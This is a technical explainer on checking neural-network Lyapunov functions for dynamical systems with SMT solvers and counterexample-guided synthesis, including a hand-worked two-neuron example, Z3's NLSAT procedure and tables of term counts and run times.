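# Checking neural Lyapunov functions with SMT solvers and counterexample-guided synthesis

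## Stability, Lyapunov functions and what an SMT solver answers

A Lyapunov function is a function of a dynamical system's state that proves, without simulation, that the system settles at an equilibrium. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea in 1892, and engineers long built such functions by hand, usually starting from the system's energy. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions. A trained network is only a candidate, because training adjusts it at a finite number of states and the proof has to cover all states. Because the network is an explicit formula in its inputs, an SMT solver can check it. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula, here one about real numbers, has a solution. It can prove that the network is a Lyapunov function or return a state where it fails.

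### The three conditions

The systems considered here have the form ẋ = f(x). The state x is a list of n real numbers, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the vector field f gives the rate at which each number changes. An equilibrium is a state where f(x) = 0, so a system that starts there stays there. A shift of coordinates moves the equilibrium to the origin.

*Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) defines asymptotic stability by two conditions. First, trajectories that start close enough to the origin must stay close to it, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that a trajectory starting within δ of the origin remains within ε of it forever. Second, trajectories must converge to the origin, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a time after which the trajectory stays within ε of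 it. A frictionless pendulum swinging near its lowest point meets the first condition but not the second.

Checking this definition directly would mean solving the differential equation from every starting state, which for a nonlinear f is usually out of the question. Lyapunov's method avoids solving it at all. On a domain D around the origin, one looks for a continuously differentiable function V with

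- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D,
- V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every other x in D.

The Lie derivative V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. By the chain rule, it equals the dot product of the gradient of V and the velocity f(x). V̇ is therefore a function of the state alone and can be computed without a trajectory.

*Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate, 2020) includes the small example ẋ = −x³ + y, ẏ = −x − y, where x and y are now the two coordinates of the state. The gradient of V = ½x² + ½y² is (x, y), so V̇ = x(−x³ + y) + y(−x − y). The xy terms cancel and leave −x⁴ − y², which is negative everywhere except at the origin, and this completes the proof for the entire plane.

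### Which starting states the proof covers

Few systems satisfy the conditions on the whole state space, and most checks cover only a bounded domain D. A trajectory that starts in D may still fail to converge, because the conditions make V decrease only while the trajectory is inside D, and it can leave D while V is still decreasing.

One example is the van der Pol oscillator, a model of an oscillating circuit, run backwards in time as in Peet's lecture on stability, which gives the equations ẋ = −y, ẏ = x + (x² − 1)y. Let V = 2x² − xy + 2y² on the box |x| ≤ 0.5, |y| ≤ 4. Then V̇ = −x² − (3 − 4x²)y² + (1 − x²)xy, which is at most −0.5x² − 1.5y² on the box. All three conditions hold there, yet the trajectory from (0, 4) crosses the left edge after about 0.13 time units and never converges, because it starts outside the closed orbit that surrounds the region of attraction.

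The argument does hold on a sublevel set, the set of states with V(x) ≤ c for some number c, if that set lies entirely inside D. To leave the set, a trajectory would have to cross the boundary V = c towards larger values, which it cannot do because V̇ < 0. So the trajectory stays in the set, and hence in D, and V keeps decreasing unless the trajectory is at the origin. The set is therefore a region of attraction, meaning that every trajectory that starts in it stays in it and converges to the origin. In the van der Pol example, the largest sublevel set that fits has c = 15/32. It is an ellipse that extends 0.5 from the origin in each coordinate, a small part of a box eight units tall.

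Engineers often have a given set of initial states and want a region of attraction that contains it. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) therefore distinguishes a plain Lyapunov function from a certificate for a prescribed initial set. A plain Lyapunov function proves that some region of attraction exists within D. The certificate requires a sublevel set that contains the whole initial set, and the Lyapunov conditions must hold throughout that sublevel set.

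### Why training data cannot settle it

To train a network as V, one samples states from the domain and minimises a loss that penalises samples where V is not positive or V̇ is not negative. Edwards and colleagues apply an increasing function to −V and V̇ at each sample and sum the results. The loss depends only on these samples, so however low it gets, V̇ can still be positive somewhere between two neighbouring samples where V̇ < 0.

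Simulation has the same weakness. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan ran a controller for a cart with a rotating arm from hundreds of initial states. It stabilised the cart, but they note that the closed loop still lacks a formal guarantee.

An example from Ahmed and colleagues shows that a wrong candidate can look correct on samples. For the system ẋ = −x − 1.5x²y³, ẏ = −y³ + 0.5x³y², the function x² + 3y² is a Lyapunov function on the whole plane, because the x³y³ terms in V̇ cancel exactly. The numerical optimiser Gurobi came close, with V = 1.00066x² + 2.99934y² after rounding, but this leaves a term of roughly −0.0027x³y³ in V̇. On the square |x|, |y| ≤ 10, V̇ is still negative everywhere except at the origin, so every sample from the square would pass. But at x = 30, y = −8, V̇ is about +10,000.

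Samples can support a proof if something else limits how the system behaves between them. In *Discovering Forward Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Kapinski and Deshmukh derive such a condition for discrete-time systems: if the sampled states are dense enough, trajectories cannot leave the candidate set. Dense sampling requires far more computation as the dimension grows. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten.

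### Asking for a violation

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. It extends a simpler problem, SAT, which concerns formulas whose variables are true or false. Given "(a or b) and (not a or not c)", a SAT solver can return a = true, b = true, c = false, which satisfies the formula. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain, for instance, real numbers and inequalities. It returns "sat" with values that satisfy the formula, or "unsat" if no such values exist. On hard formulas it may run out of time.

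Edwards and colleagues give an example with the hyperbolic tangent, a common activation function in neural networks. Let g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2, which is already a tiny network. Is there an x ≥ 0 with g(x) < 0? The answer is "unsat", and so g is nowhere negative for x ≥ 0. (Its smallest value there is about 0.18, at x = 0.)

The question in that example is the reverse of the property one wants to prove, and the same reversal works for Lyapunov functions. The conditions have to hold for all x in D, and a solver's basic operation is a search for one assignment. But "for all x the conditions hold" is the same statement as "no x violates them". So one leaves the universal claim aside and gives the solver the falsification query:

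x is in D, and x ≠ 0, and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0).

The remaining condition, V(0) = 0, can be checked by substituting the origin into V. If the solver returns "unsat", the conditions hold at every state in D. If it returns "sat", it also gives a counterexample, a specific state at which V fails. For the first example above, the query reduces to whether −x⁴ − y² ≥ 0 has a solution other than the origin, and it has none.

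The functions in the query determine which solver can handle it. Z3 is limited to polynomials here. dReal also accepts tanh, sine and exponentials, but it works with a small numerical tolerance.

### Learner and verifier

Such a query checks a given V. Finding one is harder because it means solving a formula with nested quantifiers (there exists a V such that, for all x, the conditions hold). Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) splits this task between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a candidate that meets the conditions on a finite set of states, and the verifier checks it on the whole domain. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it is added to the set and the learner tries again.

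Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the loop with the toy problem of finding a function g such that g(x) + 1 > 0 for every real x. The learner starts with g(x) = x. The verifier returns the counterexample x = −1, where g(x) + 1 = 0. The next candidate must therefore satisfy g(−1) + 1 > 0, and the learner proposes g(x) = x². The verifier finds no violation, and the loop ends.

The method comes from program synthesis. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which a programmer writes a program with holes and a slow but clearly correct specification, and a synthesizer fills the holes. For example, to isolate the rightmost 0-bit of a word x, the programmer writes ~(x + ??) & (x + ??), and the synthesizer fills in 0 and 1. One SAT solver looks for constants that give the right output on the inputs collected so far, starting with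 a single random input. Another looks for an input on which the completed program and the specification disagree. The loop must end because a program with m input bits has only 2ᵐ inputs, and it tends to end early. It took 21 rounds for a program that counts the 1-bits in a 16-bit word, which has 65,536 possible inputs.

In *Counter-Example Guided Synthesis of Control Lyapunov Functions for Switched Systems* (2015), Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan applied the loop to control Lyapunov functions, which require only that some available control action makes V fall at each state. Their candidates had the form V = c₁m₁(x) + … + cₖmₖ(x), with fixed monomials mᵢ and unknown coefficients cᵢ. Each counterexample adds a constraint on the coefficients that rules out the rejected candidate. They had earlier used dReal for the constraints and found that it needed a lot of computation even on small systems.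 This time the verifier solved a relaxed version of the problem numerically.

Ahmed and colleagues also fixed a polynomial template but used Z3 for the check. They require V̇ ≤ 0, which keeps trajectories bounded but does not guarantee convergence. At a given counterexample x, V and V̇ are linear in the unknown coefficients, so each counterexample gives the learner two linear inequalities to solve. They deliberately started from V = −‖x‖², which is negative everywhere it should be positive. On the system from the start of this discussion, ẋ = −x³ + y, ẏ = −x − y, the version that used Z3 as both learner and verifier reached ½x² + ½y² in five rounds and 1.27 seconds. On random linear systems with ten variables, it averaged 27 rounds and 45 seconds, and 7 of 100 runs hit the three-minute limit.

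### What a network adds, and what the loop can promise

A fixed template works only if it contains a Lyapunov function, and choosing the template is largely guesswork. A system whose trajectories converge exponentially has a polynomial Lyapunov function on a bounded region. But Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan point out that the degree it needs has no known bound, and raising the degree until a template works can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

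A neural network is a more flexible template, and its width and activation function determine which functions it can represent. With squared activations it is a polynomial whose coefficients are learned in training. With tanh it can represent functions that are not polynomials, and Edwards and colleagues include a benchmark that has no polynomial global Lyapunov function. But the weights no longer enter the conditions linearly, so the learner has to use gradient descent instead of linear programming. The verifier also has to check a longer formula.

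A procedure is sound if every proof it reports is correct, and complete if it always ends with a correct answer. CEGIS is sound whenever its verifier is, no matter how crude the learner is. Floating-point errors in training can produce a bad candidate, but they cannot lead to a false proof as long as the verifier checks the same formula that the user keeps.

The sketching tool was complete because it had finitely many inputs. A domain of real-valued states can supply new counterexamples forever, so the search for a Lyapunov function may never end. The solver may also time out, or the network may be too small to represent any Lyapunov function for the system. If the system is unstable, no Lyapunov function exists. These cases can look the same to the user, so Edwards and colleagues draw no conclusion about a system when their search fails.

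The check matters most when the controller is itself a network. The system then follows ẋ = f(x, k(x)), where k is the controller, so the controller's weights appear in both the vector field and V̇. Engineers have usually fitted such a controller to samples, as they have V, so neither has been tested at every state. Abate (2025) notes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that AI modules in physical systems are often black boxes, known only through their inputs and outputs, and a record of these is also a finite set of samples. If the weights are available, the controller can be included in the falsification query as a formula alongside V. An "unsat" result then covers the controller's effect at every state in the domain, including states that appeared in neither training nor simulation, but it applies to the physical machine only as far as f describes it.

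## A two-neuron network written out as a formula and checked by hand

For a network with two neurons, the falsification query is short enough to settle with pen and paper. The system is

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y,

and the domain is the disc of radius 100 around the origin, x² + y² ≤ 10,000. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, use the same system, disc and network shape as their worked example.

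Here y decays towards zero whatever x does. Since ẋ = x(y − 1), x moves away from zero while y is above 1 and back towards it once y drops below 1. Every trajectory converges to the origin, but if y starts large, x can move far from zero first.

### Unrolling the network

The network has two inputs, x and y, a hidden layer of two neurons with the square activation σ(p) = p², and one output. It has no biases, the constants that a neuron usually adds to its weighted sum. Unrolling substitutes each layer into the next until only x and y remain:

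- the neurons receive w₁x + w₂y and w₃x + w₄y,
- they output (w₁x + w₂y)² and (w₃x + w₄y)²,
- the network outputs V = w₅(w₁x + w₂y)² + w₆(w₃x + w₄y)².

Without biases, V(0) = 0 for any choice of weights. Abate and colleagues also fix w₅ = w₆ = 1, which speeds up training. This rules out negative output weights and little else. Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) recall in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* that one can rescale a neuron's incoming weights and compensate in its outgoing ones without changing the function. For example, a neuron with input 50y and output weight 1 contributes 2500y², the same as a neuron with input y and output weight 2500.

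V is now a sum of two squares and cannot be negative. It is zero only where both neurons receive zero, which means only at the origin unless the two rows of weights are proportional. (Rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) would give V = 5x², which vanishes on the whole y-axis.)

The rows (1, 0) and (0, √c) give V = x² + cy², so c is the only number left to learn. The xy term that the general network allows never helps here. Changing the sign of x leaves the system unchanged, so if V(x, y) satisfies both conditions on the disc, V(−x, y) does too. Their average also satisfies them, because both conditions are linear in V, and the xy terms cancel in the average. Dividing by the coefficient of x² then gives the form x² + cy². Adding more square neurons to the same layer would not help, since V would still be quadratic.

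### The gradient, layer by layer

For a network with k hidden layers, let zᵢ be the output of layer i, with z₀ = x the input, and let Wᵢ be the matrix of weights leading into layer i. The chain rule gives

∇V = Wₖ₊₁ · diag[σ′(Wₖzₖ₋₁)] Wₖ · … · diag[σ′(W₁x)] W₁.

Each layer contributes its weight matrix and a diagonal matrix with the slopes of its activations at the current input. For the square activation the slope is σ′(p) = 2p. In the two-neuron network the product is

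(1, 1) · diag[2x, 2√c·y] · W₁ = (2x, 2cy),

the same as differentiating x² + cy² directly. During training, Abate and colleagues evaluate this product numerically at each sample and so avoid symbolic differentiation. The verifier needs the version with x and y left in, because it has to reason about all states at once.

The dot product with the vector field is

V̇ = 2x(−x + xy) + 2cy(−y) = −2x² + 2x²y − 2cy².

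This can also be written V̇ = 2[x²(y − 1) − cy²]. Only the term x²(y − 1) can be positive, and only when y > 1.

### Three candidates

Abate and colleagues send the two halves of the falsification query, V ≤ 0 and V̇ ≥ 0, to the solver separately. For c > 0, the first half has no solution besides the origin, so we only need to check whether the disc contains any other state with V̇ ≥ 0.

The first candidate has c = 1. At (3, 2), it gives V̇ = −18 + 36 − 8 = 10, so this state is a counterexample. V̇ is negative there only if 9 < 4c, so the next candidate needs c > 2.25.

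Suppose the learner tries c = 100. At (50, 2), V̇ = −5000 + 10,000 − 800 = 4200, which is positive, so this point is a counterexample. It raises the bound to c > 625.

Now take c = 2500, which corresponds to first-layer weights of 1 and 50. For y > 1, V̇ is negative exactly when x²(y − 1)/y² < 2500. Since (y − 2)² ≥ 0, we have y² ≥ 4(y − 1), and therefore (y − 1)/y² ≤ 1/4. In the disc x² ≤ 10,000 − y², so

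x²(y − 1)/y² ≤ (10,000 − y²)/4 < 2500.

For y ≤ 1, neither x²(y − 1) nor −2500y² is positive. Their sum is zero only if both are zero, which requires y = 0 and therefore x = 0. So V̇ < 0 at every state of the disc except the origin. The query therefore has no solution, and a solver would return "unsat".

Abate and colleagues illustrate a run that also ended with the third candidate, after two counterexamples. In their run, however, gradient descent set the weights and Z3 found the counterexamples.

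The number of rounds the loop takes depends a good deal on which counterexamples the solver returns, since it can return any violating state, not necessarily the most useful one. For c = 1, the state (3, 2) only gives c > 2.25, while the state at the edge of the disc with y = 2 gives c > 2499 and would nearly have ended the loop in one round. Choosing the state where V̇ is largest does not solve this. For c = 1, that state is roughly (81.6, 57.7), where V̇ is about 750,000, but it only gives c > 113. Abate and colleagues add 20 random points from the neighbourhood of each counterexample, because the learner otherwise tends to overfit the single point and produce a long series of nearly identical failures.

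### How large c has to be

The bound of 2500 is nearly tight. With c = 2499, V̇ is not strictly negative everywhere on the edge of the disc. At y = 2 and x² = 9996, V̇ = −19,992 + 39,984 − 19,992 = 0, and nearby on the edge, at y = 1.9992, V̇ is positive, at about 0.003.

Random sampling would probably miss such a failure. Even at c = 2400, the violating states form two slivers at the left and right ends of the disc, around y = 2. Together they cover about 0.007% of its area, so a thousand uniformly random samples would miss both more than 90% of the time.

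The same calculation works for a disc of any radius r > 2. The state on the edge with y = 2 requires c > r²/4 − 1, and c = r²/4 is always enough. So c must be about 25 for radius 10, 2500 for radius 100 and 62,500 for radius 500, the largest disc for which Abate and colleagues report run times on this system. The weight on y grows as r/2.

It follows that no quadratic V works on the whole plane. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, show that no polynomial of any degree does, and no ratio of two polynomials either. They solve the system explicitly:

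x(t) = x₀e^(−t) · e^(y₀(1−e^(−t))), y(t) = y₀e^(−t).

For numbers α and k above 1, a trajectory from (k, αk) reaches (e^(α(k−1)), α) after time ln k. With α fixed, a polynomial V at the starting state grows at most like a power of k. At the later state, x is exponential in k, and V grows exponentially too, because a Lyapunov function for the whole plane must increase without limit far from the origin. For large k, V is therefore larger at the later state than at the start, which contradicts the requirement that V decrease along trajectories.

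The logarithm removes the exponential growth. The function log(1 + x²) + y² is a Lyapunov function on the whole plane, with the derivative, as given in *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012),

V̇ = −(x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²)/(1 + x²).

A network of square neurons cannot represent this function at any depth. On this system, such networks can only give proofs for bounded domains.

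The region of attraction that V = x² + 2500y² certifies covers only 2% of the disc's area. It is the largest sublevel set inside the disc, x² + 2500y² ≤ 10,000, an ellipse that extends 100 from the origin along the x-axis and 2 along the y-axis. With the coefficient of y² set to c = r²/4 for a disc of radius r, the ellipse's half-height is always 2, so a larger disc only makes the ellipse wider.

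For instance, the trajectory from (5, 10) starts outside the ellipse and leaves the disc after about 0.42 time units. When y has dropped to 2, x is e⁸, or about 2981.

### How fast the formula grows

Each additional layer with square activations doubles the degree of V, so k layers give degree 2ᵏ. Without biases, every term has exactly this degree. Finkel and colleagues give the number of possible terms, which for n state variables and square activations is the binomial coefficient C(2ᵏ + n − 1, n − 1).

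Differentiation lowers the degree by one, and multiplying by a vector field of degree d raises it by d, so the degree of V̇ is at most 2ᵏ − 1 + d. The table gives the maximum number of terms after expansion. For V̇, it assumes a vector field with linear and quadratic terms, like the one above.

| Square layers | Degree of V | Terms in V, 2 variables | Terms in V, 6 variables | Terms in V̇, 2 variables | Terms in V̇, 6 variables |
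|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 7 | 77 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 126 | 11 | 378 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 1,287 | 19 | 3,289 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 20,349 | 35 | 46,683 |

The V̇ calculated by hand has three of its seven possible terms. Even four layers give a manageable polynomial in two variables, but they give tens of thousands of terms in six.

These counts do not depend on the network's width, and the expanded formula can be far larger than the network. A network with six inputs and four hidden layers of ten neurons has 370 weights. By the formula of Finkel and colleagues, rescaling accounts for 40 of them, which leaves at most 330 independent directions in which the function can vary. Multiplied out, the function can have 20,349 coefficients, all determined by those 370 weights.

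### One formula or one variable per neuron

Full substitution, as in the hand-worked example, leaves the solver with a formula in the state variables alone. One can also skip the substitution and describe the network to the solver neuron by neuron. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) introduces a solver variable for each neuron's weighted sum and another for its activation. In this style, the query V̇ ≥ 0 for c = 2500 needs only the weighted sums p₁ and p₂:

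- p₁ = x and p₂ = 50y,
- 2p₁(−x + xy) + 100p₂(−y) ≥ 0,
- x² + y² ≤ 10,000 and (x, y) ≠ (0, 0).

The factor 100 comes from multiplying the second neuron's slope, 2p₂, by its weight of 50. The equations determine p₁ and p₂ once x and y are known, so both encodings have the same counterexamples.

For the network with four layers of ten neurons, introducing one variable per neuron replaces the 20,349-term polynomial with 40 short equations of degree 2, but raises the number of variables from 6 to 46. This looks worse overall, because exact methods for polynomials are very sensitive to the number of variables. The standard method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, divides the space into cells on which no polynomial in the query changes sign, so one test point per cell is enough. Its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables.

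But equations reduce the amount of computation needed. England, Bradford and Davenport (2019) show in *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition with Equational Constraints* that, under some technical conditions, this amount is doubly exponential in the number of variables minus the number of equations. Each neuron adds one variable and one equation, so subtracting the 40 equations from the 46 variables gives 6 again.

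The high degree also returns when the solver eliminates a variable h defined by h = p². The method combines this equation with each other polynomial that contains h, which replaces h with p² in that polynomial. England and colleagues note that Z3's algorithm uses the theory behind these decompositions without constructing a full one. It may find an answer before it has eliminated every variable, so the worst-case bound does not determine which encoding is faster on a particular network.

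A formula can also keep variables for some neurons and eliminate the rest by substitution. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) works through a toy network encoded this way. For the shallow networks common in Lyapunov work, full substitution is simpler, and the tool described in *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) automates the translation.

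### From floating-point weights to fractions

Training produces floating-point weights, but an exact solver needs exact numbers. Converting the weights to fractions loses nothing, because every finite floating-point number is an integer times a power of two. For example, a computer that stores 0.1 in the usual 64-bit format actually stores 3602879701896397/36028797018963968, which is slightly more than a tenth. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) treats stored weights as exact real numbers in this way and computes polynomial coefficients from them in rational arithmetic.

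However, exact fractions get long. A 64-bit weight has 53 significant bits, and multiplying weights through one square layer gives coefficients of about 106 bits. Two layers give about 318 bits, and three give about 742, or over 220 decimal digits. Ahmed and colleagues also mention a counterexample in which Z3 returned a coordinate of about −755,145 as a very long ratio of two integers.

It helps to round V's coefficients to a chosen precision before the check, as Edwards and colleagues do, because training often leaves tiny coefficients, around 10⁻⁸, that slow the solver down. Rounding can turn a valid candidate into an invalid one, but this is safe because the solver checks the rounded version. If training had produced 49.996 as the weight on y, c would be about 2499.6, which passes. Rounding the weight to 50 also passes, but cutting it to 49.9 gives c = 2490.01, which fails, and the solver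 would return a counterexample.

Rounding can also repair a candidate. In the work of Ahmed and colleagues, Gurobi produced a candidate that narrowly failed, and rounding its coefficients to whole numbers gives the valid Lyapunov function x² + 3y². Converting the coefficients to exact fractions did not help, because the fractions reproduce the error exactly.

We can round V because no machine ever runs it and we use it only to prove something about the system. Any function that passes the check does this equally well, even if it differs from the one training produced.

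### When the controller is a network

A controller does run on the machine. Suppose the system has an input u that the controller can set:

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = u.

To check a controller u = k(x, y), one writes k out as a formula, like V, and substitutes it for u. The resulting system has no inputs, and V̇ = ∇V · f(x, y, k(x, y)). The simplest network, a single linear neuron with weight −1, gives u = −y and therefore the system above. The controller must output zero at the origin for the origin to remain an equilibrium. With square or tanh neurons, leaving out the biases ensures this.

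A deeper polynomial controller makes the formula grow faster. If f has degree d in the states and inputs together and the controller has degree m, the closed loop can have degree dm. Edwards and colleagues used a linear controller in almost all their benchmarks. They fix the controller before each check because asking an SMT solver whether every state has a suitable input would generally scale poorly.

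If the controller is rounded for the check, the rounded controller must also be the one deployed. Let the controller be u = −ay, so that V̇ = 2[x²(y − 1) − acy²]. With a = 1 and c = 2500, the proof succeeds. But if the machine runs a = 0.999, then V̇ is +12 at y = 2 and x² = 9996. The system still converges, and a larger c would prove it, but the proof for a = 1 does not apply to the controller on the machine.

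Low-precision hardware can make such differences large. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) studies networks that compute their output by iterating towards a fixed point, which are attractive for controllers because their convergence is provable. On a digit-recognition task, rounding the trained weights to three or four bits made the iteration diverge, but it still converged with five or more. A computable condition on the change in the weights predicted this threshold.

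Even with identical weights, the deployed code may not compute the function that the solver checked, because floating-point arithmetic also rounds intermediate results. A proof about real numbers therefore does not automatically hold for the code. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a short example: in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluates to 0 from left to right, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 evaluates to 1. They built classifiers that change their behaviour when they detect such differences in the order of operations or in precision, and these misled every verifier they tested. Those were deliberate attacks, and accidental rounding in a small controller should do far less damage.

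One response is to verify the arithmetic the machine uses. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) multiplies the weights of a neural certificate by 2^f, for a chosen precision f, and drops the decimals. With f = 8, a weight of 0.7 becomes the integer 179. The solver then works with fixed-length binary integers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds that for linear specifications this kind of verification is asymptotically no harder than verification over the reals. The condition V̇ < 0 is not linear in general, so the result does not carry over directly to Lyapunov functions.

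Another response is to leave a margin in the proof. With c = 5000, the inequality holds for every a from 0.5 upwards, which covers any plausible rounding of the weight −1, but the ellipse is flatter, with a half-height of about 1.4 instead of 2. Preciado derives general tolerances of this kind for contraction metrics, which are used to prove that nearby trajectories approach each other. These tolerances turn a verified margin in the inequality into an explicit bound on how far the real system may differ from the model.

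A margin does not protect against an error of fixed size in the controller's output. If the machine applies u = −y + e with a small constant e > 0, then on the y-axis V̇ = 2cy(e − y), which is positive for 0 < y < e however large c is. The trajectory then settles at y = e, near the origin.

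## Polynomial networks checked exactly by Z3

For the planar system, c = 2500 could be found by hand because only one number was left to choose. With more neurons or state variables, gradient descent has to choose the weights and a solver has to check the inequalities. Abate and colleagues built a loop in which PyTorch trains the network and the SMT solver Z3 checks it. All the networks in their experiments use the square activation, so V and V̇ are polynomials whenever f is, and Z3 can in principle decide every query exactly.

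### The loss and the two queries

Each sample s contributes two terms to the training loss:

L(s) = LR(V̇(s) + ε) + LR(−V(s) + ε), with ε = 0.01.

LR is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant a. Abate and colleagues set a to the power of ten nearest to 1/‖f(s)‖ at the sample farthest from the origin. On the disc of radius 100, if that sample is near (70, 70), ‖f(s)‖ is about 4800 and a is 10⁻⁴. The first term of the loss then adds 10.01 for a sample with V̇ = 10 and subtracts 2 for one with V̇ = −20,000.

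With an ordinary ReLU (a = 0), samples that meet the conditions would have no influence, and training would stop once every sample passed. The leak keeps pushing V̇ down at those samples too, which leaves some margin for the states between them. For V = x² + cy² with c = 1, the state (3, 2) violates the condition, and the first term there falls by 8 for each unit increase in c. At (0, 100), which satisfies the condition, the term still falls by 2.

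With the offset ε, the loss penalises any sample where V̇ > −0.01. Every candidate has such samples close to the origin, because V̇ tends to zero there. For V = x² + 2500y², the loss penalises samples on the x-axis with |x| < 0.07, although they satisfy the Lyapunov condition. This affects only training, since the solver checks V̇ < 0 without the offset.

Z3 checks the two halves of the falsification query separately, so each contains only one polynomial, V or V̇. If Z3 finds a solution to either half, the learner receives that state and the 20 random points from its neighbourhood. The loop stops after 100 rounds without success, and verification has a limit of 30 seconds.

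### Proving an inequality with 49 test points

Alfred Tarski proved, in *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*, that an algorithm can decide every formula built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. His algorithm is far too slow to use. In 1975, George Collins published the first practical one, cylindrical algebraic decomposition.

It can be carried out by hand for the planar system on a disc of radius 4, where c = r²/4 = 4 should be enough. After dividing V̇ by 2, the query asks for a state other than the origin with

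p = x²(y − 1) − 4y² ≥ 0 and q = x² + y² − 16 ≤ 0.

The method first eliminates x. For a fixed y, p and q are polynomials in x alone, and their roots divide the x-line into pieces on which neither changes sign. So one looks for the values of y at which the number or order of these roots changes:

- q has two roots for −4 < y < 4, which merge at y = −4 and y = 4 and then disappear.
- p has two roots for y > 1, which run off to infinity as y falls towards 1, and a double root at y = 0.
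- p and q can share a root only if y³ + 3y² − 16y + 16 = 0, and the only real solution is about −6.07.

The five values −6.07, −4, 0, 1 and 4 cut the y-axis into 11 pieces, counting the values themselves, and one test value per piece is enough. For example, at y = 2, p = x² − 16 and q = x² − 12. Their four roots, at ±4 and about ±3.46, cut the line into nine cells. States in the disc have |x| ≤ 3.46, while V̇ ≥ 0 requires |x| ≥ 4, so no cell satisfies both. The roots keep their order for all y between 1 and 4, so the whole strip contains no violations.

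The other ten pieces add 40 more cells. Only one of them satisfies both inequalities, and it contains only the origin, which the query excludes. The answer is therefore "unsat", so checking 49 test points is enough to prove the inequality for infinitely many states.

With c = 1, the shared-root equation becomes y³ − 16y + 16 = 0, which has two solutions inside the disc, at about 1.08 and 3.35. For y between these values, the roots of p lie closer to the axis than those of q. At the test value y = 2, x = 3 now satisfies the conditions, so the method returns (3, 2), the counterexample found by hand earlier.

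### Computing only the cells that are needed

Z3 avoids most of this work by using NLSAT, a procedure that Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura published in 2012 in *Solving Non-linear Arithmetic*. NLSAT assigns values to the variables one at a time and computes a cell only when no value for the next variable satisfies the constraints.

On the query with c = 4, NLSAT might start with y = 2 and find that no x fits. It then computes the interval around y = 2 where the same conflict holds, here 1 < y < 4, and adds a constraint that excludes the whole interval, since discarding only y = 2 would leave infinitely many values to try. *More is Less* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2025) shows the same step on the unit disc, where a failed attempt with x₁ = 2 rules out every x₁ > 1. The learned bound need not appear in the original formula.

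If the procedure next tries y = −1, p is negative for every x. This conflict does not involve the circle, so the procedure can ignore the circle's critical value at −4 and exclude all y < 0 at once. Attempts at y = 0, ½, 1, 4 and 5 rule out the rest. The seven conflicts cover the whole y-axis, so the answer is "unsat".

For c = 1, the search could have ended with its first assignment, y = 2 and x = 3. The last query of a successful CEGIS run often takes the longest because the solver has to exclude every point instead of stopping at one counterexample.

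None of these steps involves rounding. The root shown as 3.46 is √12, and Ahmed and colleagues explain that Z3 stores such a number as a polynomial together with two rationals that isolate the root, for instance x² − 12 with 3 and 4. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) mentions this arithmetic as an added difficulty of NLSAT, because such numbers can also appear as coefficients. The procedure needs no other kind of number, because any polynomial formula that has a solution has one made up of roots of polynomials with integer coefficients.

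### The doubly exponential worst case

Eliminating variables makes the check computationally demanding. The shared-root equation above is essentially the resultant of p and q, a polynomial in the remaining variables that is zero wherever p and q have a common root. Promies and colleagues give its worst-case degree as 2d² when p and q have degree d in each variable. The next elimination takes resultants of these resultants, so the degree is roughly squared each time and grows like d^(2ⁿ) for n variables.

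A network with two layers of square activations on a quadratic vector field gives a V̇ of degree 5. The bound is then 5⁴ = 625 for two state variables and 5⁶⁴, about 5 × 10⁴⁴, for six. NLSAT has the same worst case.

### Run times by width, depth and radius

Abate and colleagues timed their loop on the planar system for six disc radii and eleven network shapes. The table gives the times in seconds for seven of those shapes. "5 + 2" means a layer of five neurons followed by a layer of two.

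| Radius | 2 neurons | 5 | 50 | 200 | 5 + 2 | 10 + 5 | 100 + 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.63 | 11.41 | 0.56 | 2.28 | 9.74 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 2.99 | 63.03 | 8.86 | 5.64 | 59.28 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 2.27 | 7.02 | 110.25 | 121.30 | 3.26 | 158.09 |
| 100 | 3.68 | 1.90 | 11.46 | 119.40 | timeout | 222.12 | timeout |
| 200 | 48.17 | 23.10 | 30.89 | 301.71 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
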